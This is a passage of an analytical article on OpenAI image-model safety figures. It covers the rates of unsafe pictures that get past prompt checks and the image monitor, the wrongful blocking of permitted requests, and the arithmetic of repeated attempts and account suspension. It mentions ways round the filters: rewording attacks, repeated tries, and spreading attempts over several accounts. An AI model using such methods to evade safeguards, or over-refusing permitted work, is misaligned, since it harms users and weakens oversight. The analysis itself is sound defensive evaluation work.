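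The one-third fall from 1.64% to 1.09% could be due to chance. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their results differ. None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant. The overall increase in safe pictures was significant, so the evidence that the new model draws fewer forbidden things is stronger than the evidence that the whole system shows fewer of them.

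OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts each category contains, but some categories may be small. Its percentages for sexual content would fit a set of as few as 193 prompts, with one unsafe picture shown by Sunburst and four by Images 2.0. With one failure in 193, the true rate could be nearly 3% (at 95% confidence). For extremism, Sunburst's rate was 0.00% and Images 2.0's was 2.56%, which could be a difference of one picture in 39.

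### What the tables can't show

The September results combine all blocks in one column, so a prompt stopped at the first policy check counts the same as a finished picture that the monitor withheld. The April figures show that the picture check was the stronger layer for Images 2.0, but the September table doesn't show whether that is still true for Images 2.5.

Neither of the two 2026 cards reports how often the system refuses permitted requests. The 2025 test showed how many permitted requests a single layer can stop. The system for Images 2.5 may be more or less restrictive than the old one. It blocked fewer hostile prompts than Images 2.0, which is a hopeful sign but weak evidence of how it treats permitted requests, such as a novelist's request for a battle scene.

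OpenAI wrote the prompts to cause violations, so the 1.09% is also not the share of all ChatGPT pictures that are unsafe. If, hypothetically, one request in 10,000 were as hostile as these prompts, 4 billion pictures a week would mean 400,000 hostile requests and about 4,400 unsafe pictures shown. Nobody can estimate the actual weekly total without the real rate of hostile requests.

The rate also depends on which hostile prompts the testers choose. With Images 2.0, forbidden pictures got past the checks in 0.9% of attempts in April but 1.64% in September. OpenAI may have used harder prompts, counted violations differently or changed the safeguards between the tests. Either number is a reasonable rough guide, but comparing Images 2.0's 0.9% in April with the newer model's 1.09% in September would wrongly suggest that the newer model was worse.

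Results from outside researchers differ far more. *PC²*, the study of misleading pictures of politicians, reached success rates of up to 86% with reworded prompts on an earlier OpenAI image model, while OpenAI measured 0.35% for political prompts on Images 2.5. The safeguards have probably improved, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the outside researchers developed a rewording method to get past the filters, whereas OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts. A provider can improve its results on a fixed set without becoming equally resistant to new methods. Running the outside researchers' method on the current system would provide the best evidence.

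OpenAI limits its findings to the test set and to the versions of the model and safeguards that it tested, so the results don't carry over to Images 2.6, which OpenAI released on 4 November 2026 with a separate system card. OpenAI also warns that its automatic labels may contain errors.

### Why account enforcement matters

If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of producing an unsafe picture, the number of tries needed for an even chance of at least one would be

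ln(0.5) / ln(1 − 0.0109) ≈ 63.2

so a user would need 64 tries. For a 95% chance, the number is 274. At the 1.64% measured for Images 2.0, the numbers are 42 and 182. These are only illustrations, since the success rate varies between prompts, and the unsafe picture that finally appears may not be the one the user wanted.

Sixty-four requests are an afternoon's work, so the checks can't hold back a patient user if failed attempts have no consequences. The provider of a closed service can change this by suspending accounts. Suppose it did so at the fifth blocked request. Safe pictures would neither help the user nor count against them, so only blocks and successes matter. If b is the share of attempts that the system blocks and u is the share that produce an unsafe picture, the chance of at least one success before the fifth block is

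1 − [b / (b + u)]⁵

With the September results for Sunburst, this gives:

| Category | Blocked (b) | Unsafe picture shown (u) | Success before the fifth block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 21.9% | 1.09% | 22% |
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.9% |
| Political | 9.2% | 0.35% | 17% |
| Wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 71% |

The rule works very well for sexual pictures, because nearly every failed attempt is blocked. It works less well for political ones, even though a single political prompt is slightly less likely to succeed. Most failed political prompts produce a safe picture instead of a block, so the user could make about 54 attempts, on average, before the fifth block. Quietly drawing a safe picture is pleasant for innocent users, but it gives the provider less warning about hostile ones unless the provider also records suspicious requests that ended safely.

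OpenAI looks for biological misuse by combining reasoning models with human reviewers who examine conversations after they take place. It uses the image monitor's findings as one of the signals, and it suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. The card describes this process only for biology. The policy on sexual images of children is stricter, and a single confirmed upload can end an account.

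A simple limit on blocks would also punish innocent people. In the 2025 test with realistic prompts, the prompt and output checks wrongly stopped 0.4% of permitted requests. An illustrator who made 1,000 permitted requests would be blocked four times on average, and would have a 37% chance of at least five blocks if the errors were independent. Someone who often draws battle scenes would probably reach the limit much sooner. A provider can reduce this problem by counting only recent blocks, giving more weight to serious violations and having a person review the account before suspending it.

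Enforcement is weakest against people who leave few failed attempts on any one account. A user can spread attempts over several accounts, or copy a wording that someone else has already found to work. A copied wording may trigger no blocks, and in that case the provider has to discover the forbidden picture after delivering it, through a later review or a viewer's report.
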